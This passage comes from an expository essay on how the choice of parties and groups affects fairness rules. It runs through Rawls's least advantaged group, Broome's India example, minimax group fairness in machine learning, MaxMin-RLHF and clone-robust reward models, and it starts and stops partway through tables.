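| | Two villages | Hill village entered twice | Both villages entered twice | Households listed separately |
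|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare under P | 4, 7 | 4, 4, 7 | 4, 4, 7, 7 | 3, 5, 7, 7 |
| Welfare under Q | 6, 4 | 6, 6, 4 | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 4, 4 |
| Maximin | Tie | Tie | Tie | **Q** |
| Leximin | **P** | **Q** | **P** | **Q** |
| Total | **P**, 11 to 10 | **Q**, 16 to 15 | **P**, 22 to 20 | **P**, 22 to 20 |
| Average | **P**, 5.5 to 5 | **Q**, 5.33 to 5 | **P**, 5.5 to 5 | **P**, 5.5 to 5 |

Entering the hill village twice reverses the recommendations of three of the four rules. Weighting each entry by its population would prevent this for the total and the average, as it did in the city's choice of water plan.

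The total and the average agree throughout because both schemes always have the same number of parties. They can disagree if the choice of scheme changes that number. Suppose only scheme P would divide the hill village into two parishes. P's total would rise from 11 to 15, even though no household gained anything, and its average would fall from 5.5 to 5.

Duplicating everyone doesn't change how these rules rank the two schemes. The total doubles for both schemes and the average stays the same. Under leximin, every level appears twice in the order from worst to best, so the first difference between the schemes is the same as before. Economists call this property *replication invariance*. It is much weaker than split invariance because duplicating everyone keeps each party's share of the list the same. Even so, *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) proves that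 leximin is the only rule for a fixed population that satisfies it along with anonymity, strong Pareto and a strong "non-aggregation" principle. Such principles limit how far gains to many people can outweigh a loss to someone worse off.

In the last column, each village consists of two households, and the hill households receive 3 and 5 under P. The total and the average are still higher under P, but maximin and leximin select Q because the worst-off household has 3 under P and 4 under Q.

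Maximin also depends on who is on the list. If the charity adds a distant village that has 2 under either scheme, the worst level is 2 under both, so maximin ranks P and Q equally. Leximin still selects Q, and the total and average still select P. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls the condition that maximin violates here "independence of non-concerned agents", and notes that the total and leximin both satisfy it. An agent told to protect the worst-off by maximin therefore needs to know whose welfare its options affect. If the list includes someone in a desperate condition whom the agent can't help, maximin may rank all the options equally.

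Leximin avoids that problem but is awkward to program, because no formula that gives each option a single score can reproduce it exactly. The lecture notes describe an approximation that multiplies the worst level by 1, the second-worst by a small number α, the third-worst by α², and so on. With α = 0.1, scheme P scores 4.7 and Q scores 4.6 on the first list. When the hill village is entered twice, P scores 4.47 and Q scores 4.66, so the approximation reverses its ranking, as leximin does.

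### Rawls's least advantaged group

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) judges a society's basic institutions from a few "relevant social positions". Most people hold two of them: equal citizenship, and a place in the distribution of income and wealth. He keeps the list short because he thought that letting every group press its own claim would produce a "chaos of competing claims". For example, free trade hurts workers in an industry that can't survive without tariffs, but it may still be just if it benefits equal citizens or the least advantaged. Rawls also looks at prospects over a whole life, so a bad decade doesn't make someone a separate party.

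Rawls called defining the least fortunate group a "serious difficulty". He suggested that it could include everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He admitted that any procedure would be "somewhat ad hoc".

The choice of who counts as worst off can change what a rule recommends. Suppose seven people have incomes of £8,000, £10,000, £14,000, £24,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £60,000, and the person with £14,000 is an unskilled worker. A reform would raise that worker's income to £17,000 and lower the poorest person's to £7,000.

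| | Average before the reform | Average after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled worker's income or less (three people) | 10.67 | **11.33** |
| Less than half the median (two people) | **9** | 8.5 |

The reform helps the least advantaged under the first definition and harms them under the second. A group's average can also fall when nobody loses. If a different reform raised the person on 10 to 13 and changed nothing else, that person would leave the half-median group, and the group's average would drop from 9 to 8.

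Rawls's worst-off group leaves some people out because he assumed that everyone had physical needs and mental capacities within the normal range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, critics including Eva Kittay, Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen objected that this ignored the needs of people with serious disabilities. Rawls replied that other principles should cover their care. His difference principle was meant to divide the benefits of cooperation among those who contribute to it. Someone who applied this principle as a general rule for protecting the worst-off would miss many of the people who most need protection.

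### Can a group stop maximin from looking at individuals?

Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) show in *Who are the least advantaged?* that many definitions of the least advantaged as a group rule out trade-offs between its members. Rawls intended the group to allow such trade-offs, so that a small loss to the very poorest could be justified by large gains to other poor people. In the 1971 edition he denied that the least advantaged were "literally the worst off individual".

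They define an option's least advantaged group as everyone below a cutoff, which may differ between options. They assume only a weak version of the difference principle, which compares two options by looking at everyone who is in the least advantaged group under at least one of them. If none of these people does worse under the first option and at least one does better, the first option is more just. This does not settle how to weigh gains against losses among these people. They also require that judgements of "more just" never form a cycle.

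These assumptions alone severely limit trade-offs. Suppose the cutoff is the average, and someone judges Y = (1, 50, 50) more just than X = (2, 3, 4) because the second and third people gain so much. A third option, Z = (1.5, 2, 2), leads to a contradiction.

1. X is more just than Z, because everyone has more under X.
2. Z is more just than Y. Only the first person is below the average under either option, and that person has 1.5 instead of 1.
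3. So if Y were more just than X, the three judgements would form a cycle.

The second step depends on the cutoff moving. The second and third people lose almost everything between Y and Z, but their losses also lower the average, so they never enter the group.

Tungodden and Vallentyne consider cutoffs set at any percentage of the mean or median up to 100. They prove that when the worst-off person under each of two options is below that option's cutoff, the option whose worst-off person has less can't be more just. This applies to a cutoff of half the median, so a planner who adopts that cutoff to avoid maximin will still end up with a rule close to maximin.

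A fixed poverty line does allow trade-offs. If the line is 10, a rule can add up everyone's benefits, ignoring anything above 10, and rank (1, 10, 10) above (2, 9, 9) by 21 to 20. A line that stays a fixed distance above the worst-off person also allows trade-offs. If that distance is 5, the line is 6 for (1, 5, 10) and 7 for (2, 2, 10). Adding up benefits below those lines gives totals of 12 and 11, so the rule ranks the first option higher even though its worst-off person has less. The earlier contradiction does not arise because the line for Z would be 6.5, which would put all three people in the group, and two of them have less under Z than under Y.

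Tungodden and Vallentyne favour lines based on the worst-off person, but they see a difficulty. In the last example, benefits between 6 and 7 count for one option and not for the other. It seems fairer to use one line for both options, set by the lowest level in either. But that line moves from one comparison to the next. If it is 2 units above the lowest level, the rule produces a cycle:

- (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) beats (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4) by 16 to 15, with the line at 3.
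- (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4) beats (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) by 18 to 17, with the line at 4.
- (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) beats (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) by 17 to 16, with the line at 3.

They could not determine whether any rule with a shared line of this sort both avoids cycles and differs from maximin. Engineers who train a model to do well for its worst-off group must also choose how to group people, although they usually define groups by traits such as age or dialect rather than by how well each person fares.

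The number of classes can matter as well as the cutoff. Rawls noticed that in a society with two classes, the difference principle selects the efficient arrangement closest to equality. An arrangement is efficient if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Any other efficient arrangement gives the poorer class less, so it must give the richer class more, which widens the gap. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, show that this also holds with three or more classes if there is *chain connection*, meaning that whenever a gain to the top class also raises the bottom class, it raises the classes in between.

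Suppose three equally large classes would have 10, 7 and 5 under one arrangement and 8, 8 and 4 under another. Maximin selects the first, but the second has the smaller gap between top and bottom. If a statistician merges the upper two classes, the averages are 8.5 and 5 under the first arrangement and 8 and 4 under the second. The first now has the smaller gap and looks better for everyone, because the merger hides that the middle class would have 7 instead of 8.

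### Indians, British and "the worst off"

Even when everyone agrees on the groups, "the worst off" can mean either particular people, whom we follow from one option to the next, or whoever is at the bottom under each option. The best-known example appears in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), which describes three possible constitutions for India in 1800, with figures for economic and social well-being. People often credit the example to Parfit, but John Broome wrote that part of the appendix.

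| Constitution | Indians | British | Level of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 140 | **115** |

Maximin selects constitution 3, and Broome thinks Rawls clearly meant his principle to select it too. But the principle requires inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". The Indians are the least advantaged under constitution 3, and they would do better under constitution 2, with 120. The British are the least advantaged under constitution 2, and they would do better under constitution 3, with 140. Taken literally, the principle therefore rules out both inequalities and leaves only constitution 1, which is the worst of the three for everyone.

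Parfit's own example has the same structure. A doctor can either cure Jack and John and leave Bill completely paralysed, or cure Jack and Bill and leave John partly paralysed. The second result is better by maximin, but John, who is worst off under it, would be better off under the first. Parfit concludes that the wording must change and maximin can stay.

Broome's objection goes further, because several of Rawls's arguments rely on the wording. Rawls wrote that the less favoured person can accept the other's advantages because they were gained in ways that improve the less favoured person's prospects. That isn't true of the Indians when constitution 3 replaces constitution 2. Broome thinks the change can be defended only by weighing the Indians' loss of 5 against the British gain of 30, which is the kind of reasoning the difference principle was supposed to avoid.

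Rawls replied that "the least advantaged" is a description, not a name for particular people. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls used a distinction from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A name like "Ann" picks out the same person in every possible situation, but a description like "whoever has the least income" can pick out different people in different situations. On Rawls's view, the parties are income positions, and the bottom position has a higher income under constitution 3 than under either of the others. Rawls also considered the example unrealistic because it left out the many constitutions that would lie between the three.

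His theory makes an exception when a society bases unequal basic rights on race or sex. The disfavoured group then becomes a relevant position, and the inequality must benefit that group. A colonial constitution that gave the British greater rights would presumably fall under this exception. The Indians would then be a party in their own right, and they could point out that constitution 2 is better for them.

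Otsuka accepts that the principle should refer to whoever is at the bottom. Otherwise it might require a society to raise today's poorest people to the top, whatever happened to everyone else. But he argues that a list of positions leaves out something morally important. In his example, Ann and Ben face one of two changes.

| | Before | After change 1 | After change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $75,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
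| Ben | $40,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Higher position | $75,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Lower position | $40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The two changes improve both positions by the same amounts, but change 1 benefits both people while change 2 costs Ann $25,000. Maximin, leximin, the total and the average all satisfy anonymity, so none of them can distinguish the changes. Anonymity only requires a rule to rank the two results equally, so Ann may still be owed a different explanation in each case.

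Otsuka holds that we owe justifications to individuals rather than to the positions they occupy, because a position has no point of view and can't gain or lose anything. He illustrates this with Zsa Zsa Gabor's joke that she kept her husband young by getting a new one every five years, which didn't keep any actual husband young.

He then tries to justify the difference principle to the people who lose by it. In one example, a society can specialize in information technology or manufacturing. If it chooses technology and follows the difference principle, mechanics earn $50,000 and mathematicians $75,000. If it chooses manufacturing and maximizes average income above a social minimum, mechanics earn $100,000 and mathematicians $40,000. The mechanics can complain that they are worse off under the first arrangement. The answer is that the second would leave the mathematicians with less than anyone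 has under the first. The Indians could receive a similar answer, since constitution 2 would leave the British with 110, less than the Indians' 115.

That answer considers only how badly off each person would be. Otsuka acknowledges that the strength of a complaint also depends on how much people stand to gain or lose. This weakens the answer in the mechanics' case, because they give up $50,000 to spare the mathematicians an income $10,000 below the mechanics' own. It strengthens the answer for constitution 3 if we compare one Indian's loss of 5 with one Briton's gain of 30. But if we add up everyone's gains and losses, constitution 2 is better whenever there are more than six Indians for each Briton. Broome said that if there were many more Indians than British, he would find it very hard to believe that constitution 3 was better.

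## Worst-off groups in machine learning

A machine-learning model can be accurate on average and still make far more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. In *minimax group training*, engineers list the groups and look for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible. This is maximin with groups as the parties and accuracy as the benefit. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write the goal as finding the model *h* with the smallest value of

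max *εₖ(h)*, taken over all groups *k*,

where *εₖ(h)* is the model's average error on the people in group *k*.

A more common goal is to give every group the same error rate, but sometimes the only way to do that is to make the model worse for groups with low error rates. Diana and colleagues compared this goal with minimax, which minimizes the highest error rate of any group. They used COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years, and grouped people by race and by sex. The minimax model had an error rate of about 32.5% for its worst group and as low as 29.5% for others. The equal-error model had an error rate of about 38% to 39% for every group, so every group had a lower error rate under minimax.

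### A game over group weights

The training algorithm is a game between a "learner", which chooses models, and a "regulator", which chooses how much each group counts.

1. The regulator starts by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(*η* × the group's error), where *η* sets the size of the step. If *η* = 1, a group with 40% error has its weight multiplied by 1.49, and a group with 20% error by 1.22.
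4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3. The final model picks at random among the models from all the rounds.

With *K* groups, ln *K* / (2*ε*²) rounds are enough to bring the worst group's error within *ε* of the lowest possible value. For *ε* = 0.05, that is about 460 rounds for ten groups and 920 for a hundred. The proof assumes that the learner always finds the best model for the current weights. That assumption holds for linear regression, but for most classifiers the algorithm is only a reasonable approximation.

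Minimax training shares maximin's split invariance, so listing a group twice doesn't change which model is best. Resampling, a popular alternative, isn't split invariant. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes it as giving every listed group equal weight during training. If an engineer lists one of two groups twice, that group's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

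### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

Minimax training protects only the groups its designers list. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) shows how a short list can leave other groups unprotected. In its example, a population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women. The acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each gender, even though the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man.

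| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | **50%** |
| White | 0% | 100% | **50%** |
| Both races | **50%** | **50%** | 50% |

An inspector who compares men with women, or black people with white people, can find no difference even when a classifier treats a smaller group, such as black women, worse than others. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

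One measure of unfairness to a group is its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. For black women this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A classifier passes if no group exceeds a chosen limit. This weighting makes small groups count for less, because nobody can measure their rates reliably. But it also lets a very fine division make a biased system look fair. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives an example with 256 people, each with a different combination of eight yes/no traits. An algorithm sorts them into two clusters by the first trait alone. The size-weighted gap is only 1/256 for each full combination of traits, but 1/2 for the first trait. An inspector therefore needs to check broad groups as well as narrow ones.

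The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Eighteen yes/no attributes produce 2¹⁸ = 262,144 full combinations, not counting broader groups defined by only some of the attributes. Kearns and colleagues define groups by a rule, such as "any combination of these attributes", instead of listing them, and train the classifier through another game. An "auditor" searches for the group that the current classifier treats most unfairly, and the learner adjusts the classifier to reduce both its errors and the fairness violations found so far. They tested this on data about US communities, with groups defined by whether a weighted sum of 18 attributes passed a threshold. The resulting classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across all such groups and still made useful predictions.

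The auditor's task is the difficult part. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants, and a group that makes up a share *α* of the population has an acceptance rate that differs from one half by *β*. Someone who knows only which applicants belong to that group can guess the classifier's decisions with accuracy 1/2 + 2*αβ*. In the example above, guessing "rejected" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, any rule that uses protected attributes to guess the decisions better than chance reveals a group that the classifier treats differently. Finding an unfairly treated group is therefore about as hard as finding a rule that predicts noisy data slightly better than chance, which computer scientists call *weak agnostic learning*. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always do this, even when the groups are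 simple combinations of yes/no attributes. That is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often find such rules in real data. But an unfairly treated group may still exist even if an auditor finds none.

Even an unlimited search could not protect every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of everyone it misclassifies. If minimax training included that group, the group's error would be 100%. If it included every possible group, all classifiers that make at least one mistake would have the same worst-group error, so minimax could not distinguish a good classifier from a terrible one.

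### When the worst group is noise

Dividing people into smaller groups also leaves less data on each group. Diana and colleagues prove a limit on how far a group's error in the training sample can be from its error in the population. The limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people sampled from the group, so the size of the smallest group determines how tight a guarantee anyone can give about the worst-off group's error.

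Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for everyone, and a tester has 1,000 examples. If the tester divides them at random into two groups, the lower measured accuracy will average about 79%. With ten groups, the lowest will average about 74%. A random division is a duplicating split, because the model's true accuracy is the same in every part. Maximin has split invariance when it uses true values but not when it uses estimates, because each duplicate's estimate has its own random error.

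Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied worst-group accuracy in prompt optimization, where software rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. On a test of whether online comments were toxic, the best of 36 prompts raised accuracy on the worst group by 1.9 percentage points, but chance alone would have raised it by 2.7 points on average. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, dividing the same examples into ten random groups reduced the number of statistically significant gains from 17 to zero, although the prompts were no less effective.

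The worst-group score can also hide progress. In a toxicity test covering six languages, one prompt improved accuracy by 6.1 points on Amharic, which had started with the lowest accuracy. German then became the lowest, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov report both figures, which seems the best solution for a test, but a training algorithm has to choose one of them. The same question of whom "the worst off" refers to arises in Broome's example of the Indians and the British.

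Merging groups can make a model look fairer. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a test in *OxonFair*. They used Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit, to train classifiers meant to accept people of every race at the same rate, and repeatedly merged the smallest racial group into "Other".

| Racial groups | Gap in acceptance rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 points | 86.5% |
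| 4 | 1.6 points | 86.7% |
| 3 | 0.7 points | 86.5% |
| 2 | 0.2 points | 86.9% |

Delaney and colleagues mainly compared running times, and the figures don't show how much of the fall came from hiding real differences and how much from removing noise. Telling the two apart would require more data on the smallest groups.

Delaney and colleagues also found that a decision tree trained with Fairlearn had no gap between groups on its training data but a gap of 8.8 points on new data. The tree had memorized its training examples, so it made no errors on them for any group. In the minimax game, a regulator would then have no reason to raise any group's weight. OxonFair, the toolkit by Delaney and colleagues, instead enforces fairness on data that the model has not trained on.

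When an attribute has no natural categories, someone has to decide where to draw the boundaries between groups. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) considers skin tone and proposes dividing people into the groups that the model treats most differently. This makes it hard to hide unfairness by moving a boundary. But a search for the largest difference will also favour divisions that look unequal by chance, so the chosen groups need to be tested again on new data.

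### The groups to protect and the groups to train on

Alloula and colleagues found that training a model with men and women as the groups can fail to make it work equally well for both. They trained 306 models on four sets of images and texts, varying the groups that the training method used. Some groupings gave worse results than training with no correction.

One test imitates a real problem with chest X-rays. A diagnostic model worked better for one sex, and balancing the training data by sex had not helped. The model was relying on visible medical equipment, such as chest drains, which was more common in X-rays of one sex. In the imitation, a pacemaker correctly indicates the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data it does so only 50% of the time, so it is useless as a clue.

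An algorithm that groups the images by sex can change only how much weight each sex receives. Even if it puts all the weight on the second sex, the pacemaker will still predict the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time, so the model will still learn to rely on it. Grouping by both pacemaker and diagnosis produces four groups, and weighting them equally lowers the figure to 50%. Alloula and colleagues attribute a grouping's success to how closely it lets the reweighted training data resemble the test data. Developers may therefore need two lists, one of the people whose results matter and one of the groups whose weights the algorithm adjusts.

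### Fairness for every grouping at once

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) doubt that there is a correct list of groups, at least for race, where South Asians and East Asians could be counted as one group or two. They therefore ask which kinds of fairness an algorithm can achieve *obliviously*, meaning for every possible collection of groups and without knowing which groups anyone cares about.

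Jalal and colleagues compare four definitions of fairness for software that reconstructs a sharp image from a blurred one. One such algorithm, PULSE, became notorious for turning a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man.

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity | The algorithm puts members of every group in the right group equally often |
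| Proportional representation | Each group has the same share of the reconstructions as of the original images |
| Conditional proportional representation | Those shares also match among all the originals that produce the same blurred image |
| Symmetric pairwise error | For any two groups, as many members of the first become members of the second as the reverse |

They prove the following results:

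- An algorithm can satisfy representation demographic parity obliviously only if it reconstructs every image perfectly.
- Two lists are enough to cause a conflict. No algorithm can satisfy parity for both {White, Asian} and {White, South Asian, East Asian} if the blurred images don't perfectly distinguish South Asians from East Asians.
- *Posterior sampling* satisfies conditional proportional representation obliviously, and it is the only algorithm that does. It also satisfies proportional representation and symmetric pairwise error, because the conditional version implies both.
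- If one group makes up more than half the population and the blurred images don't always distinguish it from the others, no algorithm can satisfy both proportional representation and parity.
- For any single partition chosen in advance, there is a way to reweight the groups so that posterior sampling satisfies parity.

Whether an algorithm achieves parity depends on how people are grouped. Suppose it assigns people to three groups, white, South Asian and East Asian. It classifies 80% of each group correctly and mistakes 10% of each Asian group for the other. Parity holds, because accuracy is 80% for every group. If the two Asian groups are merged, those mistakes no longer count as errors, so accuracy rises to 90% for Asian people but stays at 80% for white people.

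Posterior sampling picks a reconstruction at random, choosing each possible original with the probability that it produced the blurred image. If 70% of the images that could have produced a particular blur are of dogs, the algorithm produces a dog 70% of the time. This method works however the images are grouped, because probabilities add. If the shares are right for South Asians and for East Asians, they must also be right for Asians as a whole. For the same reason, splitting a state doesn't change expected value.

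PULSE searches for the most likely image, so it favours the majority. Jalal and colleagues tested both algorithms on blurred images of eight by eight pixels, after training on 80% dogs and 20% cats.

| | Cats reconstructed as dogs (of 125) | Dogs reconstructed as cats (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 (81%) | 10 (2%) |
| Posterior sampling | 70 (56%) | 59 (12%) |

Posterior sampling made similar numbers of errors in each direction, but the error rate was still almost five times as high for cats. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since the method always gives the minority the higher error rate when there are two groups. Treating cats and dogs as equally common would equalize the rates, but protecting a small group in this way requires specifying the groups in advance. Posterior sampling needs no list of groups because it gives every individual equal weight, as the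 total over residents did in the city's choice of water plan.

### Language models for the worst-off users

Companies often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses with high predicted rewards. A single reward model mostly learns what the majority likes. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's.

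Their remedy is to train the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest predicted reward. Because developers rarely know which users belong together, the method first sorts them into clusters:

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that user's choices taken together.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned users.
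4. Repeat until the clusters stop changing.

In the main experiment, the base model was Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the users. GPT-4 also compared the trained model's responses with the base model's according to each group's tastes. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. With equal numbers of users from each group, ordinary RLHF won 56.0% and 52.0%, so MaxMin-RLHF raised the worse-off group's result by 8 percentage points without lowering the other's.

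Rawls found it hard to define the least advantaged group, and here an algorithm does so by grouping users with similar tastes. But a person must choose the number of clusters. Chakraborty and colleagues used two, and their simulated users did come from two groups, so the algorithm sorted every user correctly after four rounds. With real users, the number of types is unknown. If two kinds of users share a cluster, their reward model is a compromise between them, and maximin can miss the worse-off kind, just as the water agent's district average concealed the neighbourhood with poor service.

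The reward models also do not determine which cluster is worst off. The predicted chance that a user prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in one cluster would therefore leave all its predictions unchanged, but it could change which cluster has the lowest reward and so which cluster's preferences the language model is trained to satisfy. Developers need a further assumption to put the clusters' rewards on a common scale.

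Later work suggests that finding the clusters is harder than the two-group experiment implies. *MoPLEx* (2026) generated artificial annotators from known clusters and tried to recover the clusters from the annotators' rankings. When each ranking covered only two responses, the algorithm never fully succeeded, even with 100,000 rankings. With three or four clusters, its assignments were little better than random. MaxMin-RLHF may do better when each user makes many choices, because it considers a user's choices together.

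The clearest evidence that the number of clusters affects the trained model comes from a method that doesn't use maximin. In ordinary *group relative policy optimization*, a language model writes several responses to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the average for that prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each response with past scores for a cluster of similar users. The test was to predict which film a person would watch next. Ten clusters gave better results than one, but assigning users to ten clusters at random gave no improvement. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters was smallest with about 20 clusters. With many more, each cluster had too little data and performance fell. Some of the larger gap with more clusters could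 also be chance, since the best and worst of many small clusters tend to be far apart even if the model serves everyone equally well.

Some researchers soften the maximin objective. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats MaxMin-RLHF as the extreme case of a family of rules that give more or less priority to low rewards. Less extreme rules can lose split invariance. Suppose one language model gives two clusters rewards of 5 and 5, while another gives them 4 and 6. The harmonic mean, which gives extra importance to low values, is 5 for the first model and 4.8 for the second. If the algorithm divides the second cluster into two identical ones, the first model's harmonic mean stays at 5 but the second's rises to 5.14, so the ranking reverses. Maximin prefers the first model in both cases. Similarly, *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which studies whose feedback to collect, proves that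 with a strong enough priority for the worst-off, weighting the groups differently no longer changes the best allocation, provided the groups don't overlap and their needs can all be met together.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward models together, without using clusters, so that their scores split in the same proportions as people's preferences. If 30% of people prefer the first of two responses, about 30% of the reward models should score it higher. Like proportional representation in image reconstruction, this gives a minority influence only in proportion to its size, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to protect the worst-off.

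A language model with information about its users can give different users different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user with opposite preferences between two responses. Each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the responses gives an average value of 0.5, but a model that can identify each user's type can give everyone a value of 1. This is harder when people belong to several groups at once. *K* overlapping groups can produce up to 2ᴷ combinations of memberships, and training separately for each would leave very little data per combination.

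Their algorithm instead trains one model with a guarantee for every listed group. It compares each group's results with the best that any fixed mixture could achieve for that group, so it doesn't have to decide which group is worst off. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of users, the algorithm needs about ten times as much data as it would if the group made up 10%. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mixture for the worst-served group was worth 1.08 times what the algorithm gave that group. For a standard method that ignored groups, the ratio was 1.28. The guarantee covers any group that is listed before training begins and is large enough to provide the data.

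## Duplicated candidates and divided claimants

Someone who could benefit from a longer list may lengthen it on purpose. A political party can nominate a second candidate who resembles its first, a creditor can transfer half of a debt to a relative, and a bidder can open another account. Whether this helps them depends on the rule that turns the list into a decision.

Under *plurality* rule, each voter names one candidate, so similar candidates take votes from each other. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this happened by accident. In 1934 Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary for governor of Oregon to Joe Dunne, and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, although Zimmerman and Dunne had 182,442 between them. A candidate can therefore gain by nominating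 someone similar to an opponent. The economist Nicolaus Tideman recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

### Independence of clones

In 1987 Tideman defined a group of candidates as *clones* if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Voters may still disagree about which clone is best. A rule has *independence of clones* if removing one clone from the ballot never changes either of these facts:

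- which candidates outside the group win;
- whether some member of the group wins.

The *Borda count* fails this test. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. With two candidates, only the first choice gets a point. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins 3 to 2. B's supporters then nominate B2, whom all five voters rank just below B.

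| | A | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters who rank A, B, B2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two voters who rank B, B2, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | **7** | 2 |

B now wins by 7 to 6, although no voter has changed their ranking of A and B. B's two supporters rank B2 between B and A, which doubles B's lead on their ballots. The other three voters rank B2 last, so A's lead on their ballots stays the same. The Borda count gives every listed opponent equal weight, much as the Laplace rule does with every listed state.

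*Instant-runoff voting* repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Here it eliminates B2, and A beats B by 3 to 2. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that the single transferable vote, which is the same method when there is one winner, was the only well-known rule Tideman examined that passed his test. He then proposed *ranked pairs*, which accepts majority verdicts from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. A later refinement is fully independent of clones.

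Cloning can still affect which clone wins. In an example from Berker and colleagues, nine of twelve voters prefer one clone to the other. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the preferred clone early, because only two voters rank it first, and then elects the other. A stronger condition, *composition consistency*, requires a rule to treat each group of clones as one candidate, choose the best group, and then choose the best member of that group. Berker and colleagues found a version of ranked pairs that satisfies this condition.

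### Why reward models count like Borda

The same weakness appears in AI training. A reward model gives each response *x* a score *r(x)* and usually predicts people's choices with the *Bradley–Terry* formula:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = e^r(*x*) / (e^r(*x*) + e^r(*y*)).

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. Standard training looks for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable, with a small penalty λ on large rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the best-fitting rewards satisfy this equation for every response:

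observed average win rate of *x* = λ*r(x)* + average win rate that the formula predicts for *x*.

The right-hand side rises with *r(x)*, so a response that wins more often on average must have a higher reward. The average covers all the responses in the data, so ranking by it is the same as ranking by Borda score. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues had already pointed out this link in 2023. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to 1929 work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

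The result assumes that each response can have any reward and that the data cover every pair of responses. A real reward model uses one set of parameters for all responses, so its ranking can differ from the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A.

Language models generate most of the responses that annotators compare, and they often express one answer in several ways. The number of versions annotators see depends on how the developers sampled the responses, and may have nothing to do with what people want. This duplication changes the list of answers but not the people giving feedback, whom MaxMin-RLHF divided into clusters.

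### Copying a third answer

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the problem using three responses and three types of annotator. The numbers below are values of e^r, so an annotator of the first type chooses *a* over *b* with probability 100/(100 + 10), or 91%.

| | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
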